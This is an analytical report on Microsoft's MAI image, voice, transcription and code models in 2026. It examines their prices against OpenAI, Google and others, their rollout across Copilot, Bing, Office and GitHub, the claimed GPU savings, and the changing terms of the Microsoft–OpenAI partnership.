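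Suleyman's "cheapest" claim still went too far for images. Imagen 4 Fast cost about 40% less per picture than MAI-Image-2, if Google's August price already applied in April. Customers could still buy Imagen in April, so it counts in a comparison of the lowest prices each company offered. Suleyman could have replied that Imagen was not Google's best image model. When Microsoft tested its speed against Google's in April, it chose Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image, and invideo reported that Google was to close Imagen 4 on its Gemini service on 17 August.

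Suleyman did not name an Amazon product or give a price, and neither launch post contained this information, so his claim about Amazon was unsupported.

The claim about transcription price-performance is the most likely of the three to be true. MAI-Transcribe-1 was accurate and fast for $0.36 per hour, and the claim did not cover OpenAI or specialists such as ElevenLabs. But to prove it, Microsoft would have had to show Google's and Amazon's prices alongside their error rates, and it published only an error rate for one of Google's cheapest models.

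### A cheaper image model after twelve days

On 14 April, Microsoft introduced MAI-Image-2-Efficient, or MAI-Image-2e, a cheaper image model than MAI-Image-2. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026) listed its price as $5 per million prompt tokens and $19.50 per million picture tokens. The price for picture tokens was nearly 41% lower than MAI-Image-2's. Microsoft recommended the cheaper model for product shots, marketing pictures and other high-volume work, and the original for portraits, stylised scenes and longer text inside pictures. The cheaper model could write headlines and labels but was less suited to whole paragraphs.

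At 1,024 tokens per picture, MAI-Image-2-Efficient costs $19.97 for 1,000 pictures. CloudPrice's *MAI Image 2e* lists about $0.020 per picture. Microsoft had now practically matched the price of Imagen 4 Fast, Google's cheapest Imagen model, as well as that of OpenAI's medium setting. Customers also got firmer terms, because Microsoft offered the new model with "no preview", while MAI-Image-2 was still in public preview.

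Microsoft's announcement described the model as "4x more efficient". According to a footnote, this refers to the number of pictures each Nvidia H100 chip could make, adjusted for how long users waited. The price fell by only 41%, so Microsoft evidently kept a large part of the saving, although chips are not the only cost of running a service.

Microsoft's guide for developers contains this mistake. Its cost calculator estimates the price of MAI-Image-2-Efficient by multiplying the price of MAI-Image-2 by 0.25, and it lists picture costs as about 75% lower. For 100,000 pictures, this method gives $871 before the cost of prompts. At the list price, the same number of tokens would cost $2,059, more than twice as much.

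The new model was also 22% faster than MAI-Image-2, and Microsoft reported that it was 40% faster on average than other leading models. The second comparison is less certain because it includes differences between services as well as models. Microsoft accessed Google's models through Google's AI Studio and its own through Foundry.

### OpenAI's price rise and Microsoft's more expensive models

A week later, on 21 April, OpenAI released GPT Image 2, which had a lower token price but, for most purposes, cost more per picture. Microsoft, which also sells the model through Foundry, listed it at $30 per million picture tokens, compared with $32 for GPT Image 1.5 at OpenAI. Joe (2026) reported OpenAI's prices per picture on the same day in *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high*.

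| Quality | GPT Image 1.5, per picture | GPT Image 2, per picture | Tokens implied for GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.009 | $0.006 | about 200 |
| Medium | $0.034 | $0.053 | about 1,770 |
| High | $0.133 | $0.211 | about 7,030 |

A medium-quality picture from OpenAI became more than 50% more expensive with GPT Image 2, which used far more tokens, although each token cost 6% less. MAI-Image-2 had not changed, but it was now about a third cheaper than GPT Image 2 at medium quality. Microsoft's claim to be cheaper than OpenAI on images was therefore more accurate at the end of April than when Suleyman made it. However, GPT Image 2 was also much better, as its large lead on Arena showed, so customers were no longer comparing pictures of similar quality.

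In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* listed MAI-Image-2.5 at $47 per million image tokens, 42% more than MAI-Image-2 and far more than GPT Image 2. But MAI-Image-2.5 used 1,024 tokens per image, so 1,000 images cost $48, compared with $53 for GPT Image 2 at medium quality.

Because MAI-Image-2.5 could edit pictures, Microsoft now had to charge for the ones customers uploaded. The price was $8 per million tokens, again the same as OpenAI's. Uploads can cost more than the picture the model produces. On OpenAI's forum, a developer described giving GPT Image 1.5 four pictures to combine into one, and reading them accounted for 19 cents of the 23-cent total.

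The faster MAI-Image-2.5 Flash cost $19.50 per million picture tokens, the same as MAI-Image-2-Efficient, and $1.75 per million tokens for prompts and uploads. Customers could therefore switch to a newer model, which could also edit pictures, without paying more for the pictures it produced.

Microsoft AI introduced MAI-Image-2.5 Pro in July at $106 per million picture tokens, more than three times the April price of MAI-Image-2. If it also used 1,024 tokens per picture, 1,000 pictures cost about $109, roughly half the price of GPT Image 2 at high quality. By the summer, Microsoft was selling pictures at about 2, 5 or 11 cents each, depending on the version.

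In July Microsoft priced MAI-Voice-2 Flash at $15 per million characters and described it as 32% cheaper than MAI-Voice-2. This implies that MAI-Voice-2 cost about $22, the same as MAI-Voice-1. The 500,000-character book would cost $7.50 with the Flash version, the same as with Azure's older neural voices. Microsoft took about three and a half months to match that price with an MAI voice.

### Cheap recordings and expensive live transcription

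In June, Microsoft replaced its first transcription model with MAI-Transcribe-1.5, which is faster and supports more languages, and kept the price at $0.36 per hour. Microsoft AI called the new version the most cost-effective transcription model "of any hyper-scaler", a comparison that again left out OpenAI.

On 3 September, Microsoft AI announced MAI-Transcribe-2 at $0.10 per hour, 72% less than before, and called it "the best price on the market". It was well below OpenAI's prices. In OpenAI's autumn price list, GPT-Transcribe cost $0.0045 per minute, or $0.27 per hour, and the mini model still cost $0.18 per hour.

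| Service, autumn 2026 | 1,000 hours of recordings |
|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | $100 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-mini-Transcribe | $180 |
| OpenAI GPT-Transcribe | $270 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-Transcribe | $360 |

MAI-Transcribe-2 also identified speakers, so the call centre in the earlier example could now get the feature it needed at the lowest of these prices. But Microsoft described $0.10 as a "limited-time offer until the end of the year" and did not announce a later price. If the price returned to $0.36 in January 2027, the same 1,000 hours would cost $360 again.

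Artificial Analysis reported that the streaming version of MAI-Transcribe-2, used for live transcription, cost $0.54 per hour, more than five times as much as the version for recordings. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026) reproduced the comparison on 1 October. The headline leaves out the word "streaming", which makes the $9 look like the price of the version for recordings. At $0.10 per hour, that version cost $1.67 per 1,000 minutes.

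| Live transcription service, autumn 2026 | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | $17.00 | $1,020 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | $9.00 | $540 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | $9.00 | $540 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | $6.50 | $390 |
| Deepgram Flux | $6.50 | $390 |

A fifth competitor, Cartesia's Ink-2, cost less than half as much as Microsoft's model. So in live transcription Microsoft was cheaper than OpenAI and level with Google, but more expensive than three companies that specialise in speech. By contrast, Suleyman had promised in April to beat Google and had not mentioned OpenAI.

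### Prices relative to competitors in November

By the Ignite conference in November, Microsoft was advertising several of its models by comparing their prices with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Microsoft AI, MAI Code 2 cost about 40% as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The smaller MAI Code 2 Flash cost 65% as much as GPT-6 Luna and 20% as much as Claude Haiku 5.5. The security model MAI Cyber 2 Flash cost less than 2% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra.

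Percentages like these can refer to the price per token or to the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Microsoft specified the cost per task for the security model. If it meant token prices for MAI Code 2, that model would cost about $0.80 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, based on the $2 and $10 that OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed for GPT-6.1 Sol in November.

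OpenAI also lists a second set of prices at exactly half the standard ones, which fits its batch discount. If so, a customer who could wait would pay $1 and $5 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft's model would still be cheaper, but by 20% instead of 60%, unless Microsoft offered a similar discount.

The comparison for images was the most favourable to Microsoft. Microsoft AI said that MAI Image 2.7 cost 20% as much as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6, citing Artificial Analysis, and also ranked its model ahead for editing. OpenAI still charged $30 per million image tokens. As in April, the gap depends on the quality setting. GPT Image 2 cost 35 times as much per image at high quality as at low. If GPT Image 2.6 has a similar range, a model that costs a fifth as much as its high setting would still cost several times as much as its low one.

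## How the models reached Foundry, Copilot and other Microsoft products

Microsoft sold the April models to outside developers, but it also wanted them for Copilot, Bing, PowerPoint and Teams. It is hard to tell from the launch coverage how far it had got, because some accounts have a model already running in a product while others have the same model still in testing there. A model can be in any of four states:

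- **On sale:** developers can pay to use it in their own software, whether or not Microsoft uses it in any product.
- **In testing:** Microsoft is trying it inside a product, usually with a limited number of users, and may still decide against it.
- **In rollout:** Microsoft is moving users to it in stages, so two people using the same feature may get different models.
- **In general use:** ordinary users of the feature get it.

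These states can overlap. In early April MAI-Image-2 was on sale in Foundry, running in Copilot and in rollout in Bing.

### Which products used the models in April

Moneypenny told developers that the three models were "the same models already powering our own products", naming Copilot, Bing, PowerPoint and Azure Speech. This is roughly right for the models taken together, but it does not mean that each model was running in every product. Azure Speech is an odd item on the list because Microsoft sells the two speech models through it, so powering Azure Speech is much the same as being on sale. Further down, Moneypenny wrote that Microsoft was "also implementing" MAI-Image-2 in Copilot, Bing Image Creator and PowerPoint, which suggests that the work was unfinished.

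Suleyman based his claim about MAI-Image-2's speed partly on requests from Copilot users, so the model was already making pictures for them. He also said that "phased rollouts" were under way in Bing and PowerPoint. On the 29 April earnings call, Nadella told investors that the models were "already powering" image generation in both products (Microsoft, 2026). He did not say how many users had the new model.

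Accounts differ on how far Microsoft had deployed MAI-Transcribe-1 in its products. Moneypenny wrote that it "drives" transcription in Copilot's Voice Mode and a new dictation feature. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was rolling it out across Copilot Voice and Teams, while VentureBeat reported that Microsoft was testing it in both. On the April call, Nadella said only that Microsoft was "working towards" using it for transcription in Copilot and Teams.

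Nadella's account deserves the most weight. He spoke almost four weeks after the others, when any rollout should have been further along, and executives have legal reasons to be careful about what they tell investors. VentureBeat's description is the closest to his. Moneypenny may have been describing what test users of Copilot got.

Teams was due to get Microsoft's transcription model later still. In July, *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, reported that Suleyman said the model would reach Teams in the coming months.

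| Model | Where | State on 2 April 2026 | State on 29 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | Foundry, through Azure Speech | On sale | On sale |
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | Copilot Voice Mode | In testing | Not yet in general use |
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | Teams | In testing | Not yet in general use |
| MAI-Voice-1 | Foundry, through Azure Speech | On sale | On sale |
| MAI-Voice-1 | Copilot Audio Expressions and Podcasts | In general use | In general use |
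| MAI-Image-2 | Foundry | On sale | On sale |
| MAI-Image-2 | Copilot | Probably in general use | Probably in general use |
| MAI-Image-2 | Bing and PowerPoint | In rollout | In use, share of users unknown |

### How developers got access

Microsoft offered all three models through Foundry, but the speech models ran in Azure Speech. To get a transcript, a developer set up an Azure Speech resource and sent the recording to the LLM Speech API, which lets other programs call the model. The API returned the text and the length of the recording. Microsoft AI warned that Azure's software development kit might not work in some cases, in which case developers would have to send web requests directly to the service. Developers deployed MAI-Image-2 in Foundry and sent it prompts through an image API. They created custom voices through Personal Voice, an Azure Speech feature that required Microsoft's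 approval.

The models were only in public preview for developers, but Microsoft could use them in Copilot because it controlled both the model and the product and could switch back if something went wrong. A model in preview could therefore already be in Microsoft's own products, though even general use in Copilot gave outside customers no guarantee.

Moneypenny also wrote that the models were available "exclusively on Foundry", so a company that ran its software on Amazon's or Google's cloud needed an Azure account as well. This restriction loosened with the successors, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 and MAI-Image-2.5, which the resellers OpenRouter and fal later listed, although OpenRouter still sent its customers' recordings to Azure. MAI-Transcribe-1 had required an Azure resource in one of two American regions, but Microsoft AI served version 1.5 from the central United States, Sweden and Southeast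 Asia, and routed requests to those locations.

On Foundry, the MAI models competed with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft earned money whichever ones customers chose. Nadella told investors in April that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, and that the number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in a quarter.

In *Microsoft’s New In‑House AI Models (MAI‑Transcribe, MAI‑Voice, MAI‑Image)* (kumar_rahul, 2026), a Microsoft employee argued for choosing MAI because developers could now handle speech, voice and images "without relying on external AI providers" and manage access with the same Azure controls they used for everything else. The argument about independence is weaker for speech than for images, because Azure had sold Microsoft's own transcription and voices for years.

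### Why Microsoft wanted to run its own models

When a customer pays a fixed monthly fee for Copilot, each extra request adds to Microsoft's computing bill but brings in no more revenue. Microsoft pays to train a model once, and a model that is cheaper to run saves money on every request, so the case for building one is strongest in products that people use constantly.

Nadella and Suleyman had both cited lower cost of goods sold in their March memos. UC Today's *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* reports that Suleyman told CNBC at the time that his job was to create models highly optimised for that cost. The memos also announced a new Copilot leadership team that included Suleyman and the people who ran the products, so that models and products would develop together.

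Investors were asking when the spending would pay off. Fortune (2026) calculated that Microsoft's shares fell 34% between 28 October 2025 and 27 March 2026, and reported that fewer than 4.5% of the 450 million customers of the Microsoft 365 office software paid for Copilot features. On the April call, just after Microsoft forecast about $190 billion of capital spending for 2026, the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler said that the gap between capital spending growth and revenue growth "makes investors a bit nervous".

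Low Copilot sales made cheaper models more urgent, but also limited how much those models could save, since fewer users make fewer requests. That limit eased quickly as paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats grew from over 20 million in April to over 30 million in July.

How much Microsoft saves also depends on whose model it replaces. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in April that the technology the company received from its partnerships was "obviously free to us for a long time". She was most likely referring mainly to OpenAI. If so, replacing an OpenAI model saves Microsoft money only if its own model needs less computing power or runs on cheaper chips. IT之家, however, described Microsoft as getting OpenAI's technology at a discount, not for free.

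Anthropic's models were more expensive for Microsoft than OpenAI's. According to IT之家, Suleyman said in June that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and aimed to reduce and eventually eliminate that cost. Replacing a Claude model in Excel may therefore save Microsoft more than replacing an OpenAI model that needs the same number of chips.

Efficiency became more valuable because computing power was scarce, and Hood expected the shortage to last at least through 2026. When Copilot needs fewer GPUs, Microsoft can rent the spare ones to Azure customers. This seems to have happened by the autumn, when AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call, attributed some of Foundry's revenue growth to more efficient use of GPUs and extra capacity for customers.

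### What it would take to verify the saving

A simple version of the calculation for one product is:

yearly saving = requests × (old cost per request − new cost per request) − yearly cost of building and maintaining the model

On the April call, Nadella described "early signals" of a 67% increase in GPU efficiency with MAI-Transcribe-1 and of up to 260% with MAI-Image-2. A 67% increase means that the same work needs about 40% fewer GPUs. Suleyman had claimed a saving of half at launch, but he was comparing the model with competitors' models, and Nadella did not specify what he was comparing it with.

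By July Microsoft had larger figures for newer models. Microsoft AI published most of them in its announcement of MAI Image 2.5 Pro.

| Use | Model | Microsoft's figure | Computing cost left for the same work | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (April) | MAI-Transcribe-1 | 67% more efficient | 60% | Not stated |
| Images (April) | MAI-Image-2 | Up to 260% more efficient | 28% at best | Not stated |
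| Image editing in OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5 | 2.5 times as efficient | 40% | Not stated |
| Images in PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5 | Up to 84% lower GPU cost | 16% at best | GPT Image 2 |
| Call centres in Dynamics 365 | MAI-Voice-2 Flash | Up to 89% lower GPU cost | 11% at best | Not stated |

The percentages in the fourth column assume that cost falls in proportion to the number of GPUs. Savings described as "up to" a figure are maximums, so the average saving could be much smaller. On the July earnings call, Nadella left out "up to" for Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, and told investors that GPU costs there had fallen by 89% (transcript in Microsoft, 2026).

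PowerPoint is the best documented case because Microsoft named the model it compared against. But part of the 84% may come from using one of GPT Image 2's expensive quality settings as the baseline.

Even a large percentage gain can save little money. Suppose Microsoft transcribes a billion hours of meetings a year at a computing cost of 10 cents an hour (both figures are invented). The 67% gain would cut the annual bill from $100 million to about $60 million. The saving of $10 million a quarter would be about 0.04% of Microsoft's cost of goods sold, which was roughly $26.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investors would not notice a saving that small in the accounts. A cheaper language model for Copilot could matter much more.

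To check the real saving, an outsider would need to know:

- how many requests each product sends to MAI models;
- what each request cost before and after the switch, on which chips;
- how much less Microsoft pays Anthropic;
- what Microsoft spends on training, data and staff for the models;
- how often users have to repeat a request because the result was poor.

Microsoft reports that users of OneDrive, its file storage service, saved edited pictures 26% more often after the switch to MAI-Image-2.5. If they saved more because the pictures were better, the model's low price did not come at the expense of quality.

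Microsoft's margins don't show whether the MAI models lowered its costs. Microsoft Cloud's gross margin was 66% in the first quarter of 2026, 65% in the second and 66% in the third, each lower than a year earlier. Hood said that efficiency gains had partly offset the cost of new AI infrastructure and growing use, but those gains included improvements to chips and software as well as cheaper models. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft expected its total cost of goods sold to grow by 26% to 27% in the last quarter of the year, faster than its revenue. The increase might have been larger without MAI, but no public figure shows by how much.

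### Excel, Outlook and GitHub in July

On 7 July Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun using MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some work in Excel and Outlook. Its source was one unnamed person familiar with Microsoft's AI strategy. Wheatley (2026) recounted in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* that MAI models now handled "tens of thousands of prompts" that Microsoft had previously sent to its partners' models.

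Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* said this was the weekly number, while Copilot processed millions. Even 90,000 prompts out of three million would be 3%. The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026) also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic. The word "Ditching" in Wheatley's headline is therefore much too strong, and the article itself acknowledged that the shift covered a small fraction of Microsoft's AI use.

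Wheatley and The Next Web both gave cost as a reason for the change. The Next Web also cited data residency, or rules about which country a customer's data must stay in.

Microsoft added MAI-Code-1-Flash to GitHub Copilot in June, but programmers could still use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models there. They may have used the new model for some tasks they would otherwise have given to the others.

On 23 July, Microsoft confirmed the main points of Bloomberg's story when Microsoft AI announced that its Excel model was in live use and could run on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips as well as the newest ones. During a chip shortage, the ability to use older chips may be as useful as the lower cost, because Microsoft could save its best chips for work that needed them.

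Microsoft reported in the same announcement that millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash in GitHub Copilot. They accepted about 10% more of its code than of code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and were 6% to 11% more likely to come back on several days. Both competitors are small models, so the figures do not show that MAI-Code-1-Flash could replace a frontier model. Microsoft did not say whether it had assigned developers to the models at random. If developers chose their own model, those who chose MAI-Code-1-Flash may have had easier tasks.

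Microsoft's statements about Outlook were less clear. ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’* reported that Nadella wrote the same day of "promising early results" from products including GitHub Copilot and Outlook, and it called them pilots. Microsoft AI said it was still training models for products including Outlook. Together with Bloomberg's report, these statements suggest that some Outlook requests already went to an MAI model but that Microsoft had not finished the switch.

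Copilot Chat, the general assistant for office workers, was on the list of plans but did not yet use MAI. PowerPoint was also on that list, although it already used MAI for its image tools. Microsoft AI was still training a model for PowerPoint's other tasks. A product that "uses MAI" may therefore use it for only some features.

### Speech and image products by the summer

Microsoft's products used the April models only briefly. At the Build conference in June, Microsoft said it was integrating MAI-Transcribe-1.5 into Copilot, Teams, GitHub and the Dynamics 365 call-centre product. Microsoft AI's July post listed the products already running MAI models, and the list did not include Teams or Copilot's Voice Mode. MAI-Transcribe-1 may therefore never have reached general use in Teams.

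The July list included Dragon Copilot, an assistant that helps doctors write notes. About 170,000 medical providers used it. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 had replaced an older model in Dragon Copilot for multilingual recordings, and Microsoft AI reported that transcription errors had halved for most languages in internal tests. In June, Microsoft was still offering the model to outside customers only as a preview.

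| Product | MAI model | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | MAI-Image-2.5 | Default in July |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5 | Default for the main kinds of image editing in July |
| PowerPoint images | MAI-Image-2.5 | In production in July |
| Dynamics 365 call centres | MAI-Voice-2 Flash | In production in July |
| Dragon Copilot | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | In use for multilingual recordings in July |
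| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Available beside partners' models since June |
| Excel | A version of MAI-Code-1-Flash | Live for some tasks in July |
| Outlook | An MAI model | Early use in July |
| Teams | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Integration under way in June |
| Copilot Chat | A specialised MAI model | In development in July |

Microsoft had moved fastest with images and synthetic speech, where it could change one part of a product without changing the rest. Language models are harder to replace because the same assistant may have to answer a simple question about a spreadsheet and then plan a project.

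### Choosing a model for each request

In the autumn Microsoft increasingly let software choose which model should answer. Nadella said on the October earnings call that 90% of Copilot queries now used "auto mode", which picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft could send easy requests to an MAI model and hard ones to OpenAI or Anthropic without the user having to choose, and it could change the split from one day to the next. In July Nadella had described this flexibility as protection against disruption, because "every model is substitutable".

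The 90% is the share of queries that used automatic selection, so it doesn't show how many went to MAI models. Similarly, the savings Microsoft reported for Copilot Fusion apply to Fusion as a whole, not to MAI models in particular. According to AlphaSense's summary, Fusion cost up to 77% less and responded up to 40% faster at frontier-level quality.

Microsoft still expected to need its partners for the hardest work. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft wanted MAI models to approach the abilities of leading models within three to six months of those models' release. Even if it met that goal, the newest capabilities would come from another company for much of the year. No figure published by early December showed that MAI models were handling most of Copilot's requests.

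Microsoft was also changing how it charges for Copilot. From 1 December it planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for eligible services in Copilot Business, the version for companies with up to 300 users, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Microsoft keeps whatever it saves by using a cheaper model under a fixed subscription, but with usage-based billing it can either keep the saving or pass it on by charging fewer credits for the same task.

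## Microsoft's statement that its OpenAI partnership was unchanged

In his launch interview with VentureBeat, Suleyman said, "Nothing's changing with the OpenAI partnership." He expected it to last "at least until 2032 and hopefully a lot longer", and he called OpenAI "a phenomenal partner".

Microsoft did not repeat this in its official posts that day. Moneypenny's announcement to developers, Microsoft AI's post on MAI-Transcribe-1 and the June version of Suleyman's launch post do not mention the partnership. They mention OpenAI's products only as transcription models that Microsoft claimed to have beaten. The assurance therefore comes only from what one executive told a reporter. The latest official statement on the partnership was then almost five weeks old.

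Whether Suleyman was right depends partly on what the contract allowed, and the two companies had already rewritten it several times.

### The 2019 deal and the AGI clause

The partnership dates from 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In return, Microsoft built the cloud infrastructure that OpenAI needed.

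The limit to "pre-AGI" technology was a serious risk for Microsoft. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is too vague for a contract because it doesn't specify which jobs count or who measures performance.

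The companies later agreed on a financial test for AGI, according to a December 2024 report by The Information that Willison quotes. Under the undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, one of those investors, because OpenAI could not end the licence just by announcing a scientific breakthrough.

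The contract also restricted what Microsoft could build, through the ban on pursuing AGI and the cap on computing power that Fortune reported. The AGI ban would apparently have lasted through 2030, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*.

The cap effectively limited model size, because the computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Under the cap, Microsoft could have made a model larger only by training it on less data, which usually makes a model worse.

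OpenAI had accepted restrictions too. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies ended that exclusivity in January 2025, but Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new computing contracts before going to another provider.

### The October 2025 agreement

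Suleyman told VentureBeat that Microsoft had renegotiated the contract "back in September of last year", but the binding agreement dates from October. Microsoft announced it on 28 October and told investors on an earnings call the next day that it had closed a "new definitive agreement". In its quarterly report for the period to 31 March 2026, Microsoft (2026) also gives October as the month of signing.

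A definitive agreement is normally the binding contract that follows a preliminary one, so Suleyman may have meant the month when the companies settled the outline. The ban on pursuing AGI ended in October. According to VentureBeat, Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that the ban had applied "up until a few weeks ago".

In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2025) published the main terms:

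- Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies.
- OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.
- If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.
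- Until AGI, Microsoft's licence would be exclusive, and OpenAI would offer its API only on Azure.

The stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft would have held 32.5% without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products expires in 2032, the date in Suleyman's statement, but other parts of the deal could end much sooner. Nadella told investors in October that the exclusive rights and the revenue share would continue "until AGI or through 2030". Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

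The earlier expiry of the research rights matters for a company that wants to build its own models. The licence to 2032 covers a model's architecture, its weights (learned parameters) and the code for running and fine-tuning it, so Microsoft can run and adapt OpenAI's models. Knowing how OpenAI trained them would help Microsoft more in building better ones.

Microsoft also remained under a narrower limit. If it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached, the models could not exceed certain computing thresholds. Microsoft did not publish the thresholds but described them as far larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. The published terms set no such limit on models Microsoft built without OpenAI's technology.

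### The February 2026 statement

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) later reported that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business would be the only outside provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI also planned to use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

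Microsoft and OpenAI both published a joint statement in response the same day. In *Microsoft and OpenAI joint statement on continuing partnership*, Microsoft (2026) wrote that the announcements did not change the October terms in any way. The exclusive licence, the revenue share, the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it all stayed the same.

Azure also remained the only host for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. A stateless request made to an OpenAI model through Amazon would still run on Azure. OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, would stay on Azure too. Microsoft received a share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies, so it stood to earn something from the Amazon deal.

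Microsoft was apparently less comfortable with the Amazon deal than the joint statement suggests. Foley wrote that Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal but did not take legal action.

### Four meanings of "unchanged"

Suleyman's statement that the partnership was unchanged is true of the contract. As far as the published terms show, the contract already allowed Microsoft to build models that compete with OpenAI's, and the launch did not alter any of its terms. But "partnership" could also mean the money that passes between the companies, Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models, or how much each company needs the other, and unchanged terms don't show that these stayed the same.

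Suleyman was right that the contract terms had not changed. The companies announced no changes to them between their February statement and late April. In February they also said the partnership was designed to give each company room to pursue new opportunities independently, as Microsoft did by building the MAI models.

The launch had no visible effect on the companies' financial relationship either. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion in cloud contracts that it had signed but not yet fulfilled. OpenAI accounted for 45% of that, according to Foley, or about $281 billion. By comparison, Microsoft would receive $36 million for transcribing 100 million hours of customers' audio with MAI-Transcribe-1, about 0.01% of the value of OpenAI's orders.

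Microsoft also remained a large shareholder in OpenAI. By 31 March, two days before the launch, it had paid $11.8 billion of its $13 billion commitment, according to its quarterly report. It therefore had a financial interest in OpenAI's success even where the two companies' models competed.

The statement is weaker on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models. Microsoft was already moving image generation in Copilot and Bing to MAI-Image-2, and by July it had also moved some work in Excel and Outlook to its own models. This did not breach the published terms, which give Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models but do not require it to.

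However, Microsoft was still developing new uses for OpenAI's technology. On the 29 April earnings call, Nadella told investors that Microsoft was building on it to improve how Copilot searches for workplace information and how its Researcher agent adjusts its reasoning to each request. OpenAI was also becoming one of several suppliers whose models Microsoft combined. For example, Nadella described using Anthropic's Opus to produce work in Excel and OpenAI's Codex to check it.

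Microsoft and OpenAI's dependence on each other had been changing for more than a year. OpenAI had arranged to use Google's cloud in the summer of 2025 and then made its deal with Amazon. Microsoft had started offering Anthropic's models and building more of its own. Suleyman called Microsoft "a platform of platforms" in the same interview where he said nothing was changing. The April models reduced Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI a little further, but only for speech and images.

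The partnership could weaken even if everything Suleyman said about the contract is true. Microsoft could send OpenAI half as many Copilot requests next year, and OpenAI could give most of its new computing work to Amazon, without either company breaking a published term.

This objection is convincing, but it mostly concerns a change that began before the launch. The companies had been loosening their ties since at least January 2025, and the October agreement allowed Microsoft to compete at the highest level. Suleyman's statement is accurate if he meant that the three new models did not alter the deal, but it is misleading as a description of where the relationship was heading.

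### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract twenty-five days after the launch. Microsoft (2026) listed the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, and OpenAI (2026) published the same announcement.

| Term | On 2 April 2026 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
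| OpenAI's use of other clouds | Restricted, with stateless APIs only on Azure | All products allowed on any cloud |
| New OpenAI products | No published rule that Azure gets them first | First on Azure, with an exception |
| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Continuing | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

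Microsoft also remained a major shareholder, and the companies announced no change to OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment.

The companies amended the partnership's terms in the month after Suleyman said "nothing's changing". His other claim held, since Microsoft kept its licence through 2032. The companies did not say in their announcement when they began negotiating, so the announcement is not evidence that Suleyman knew on 2 April that new terms were coming.

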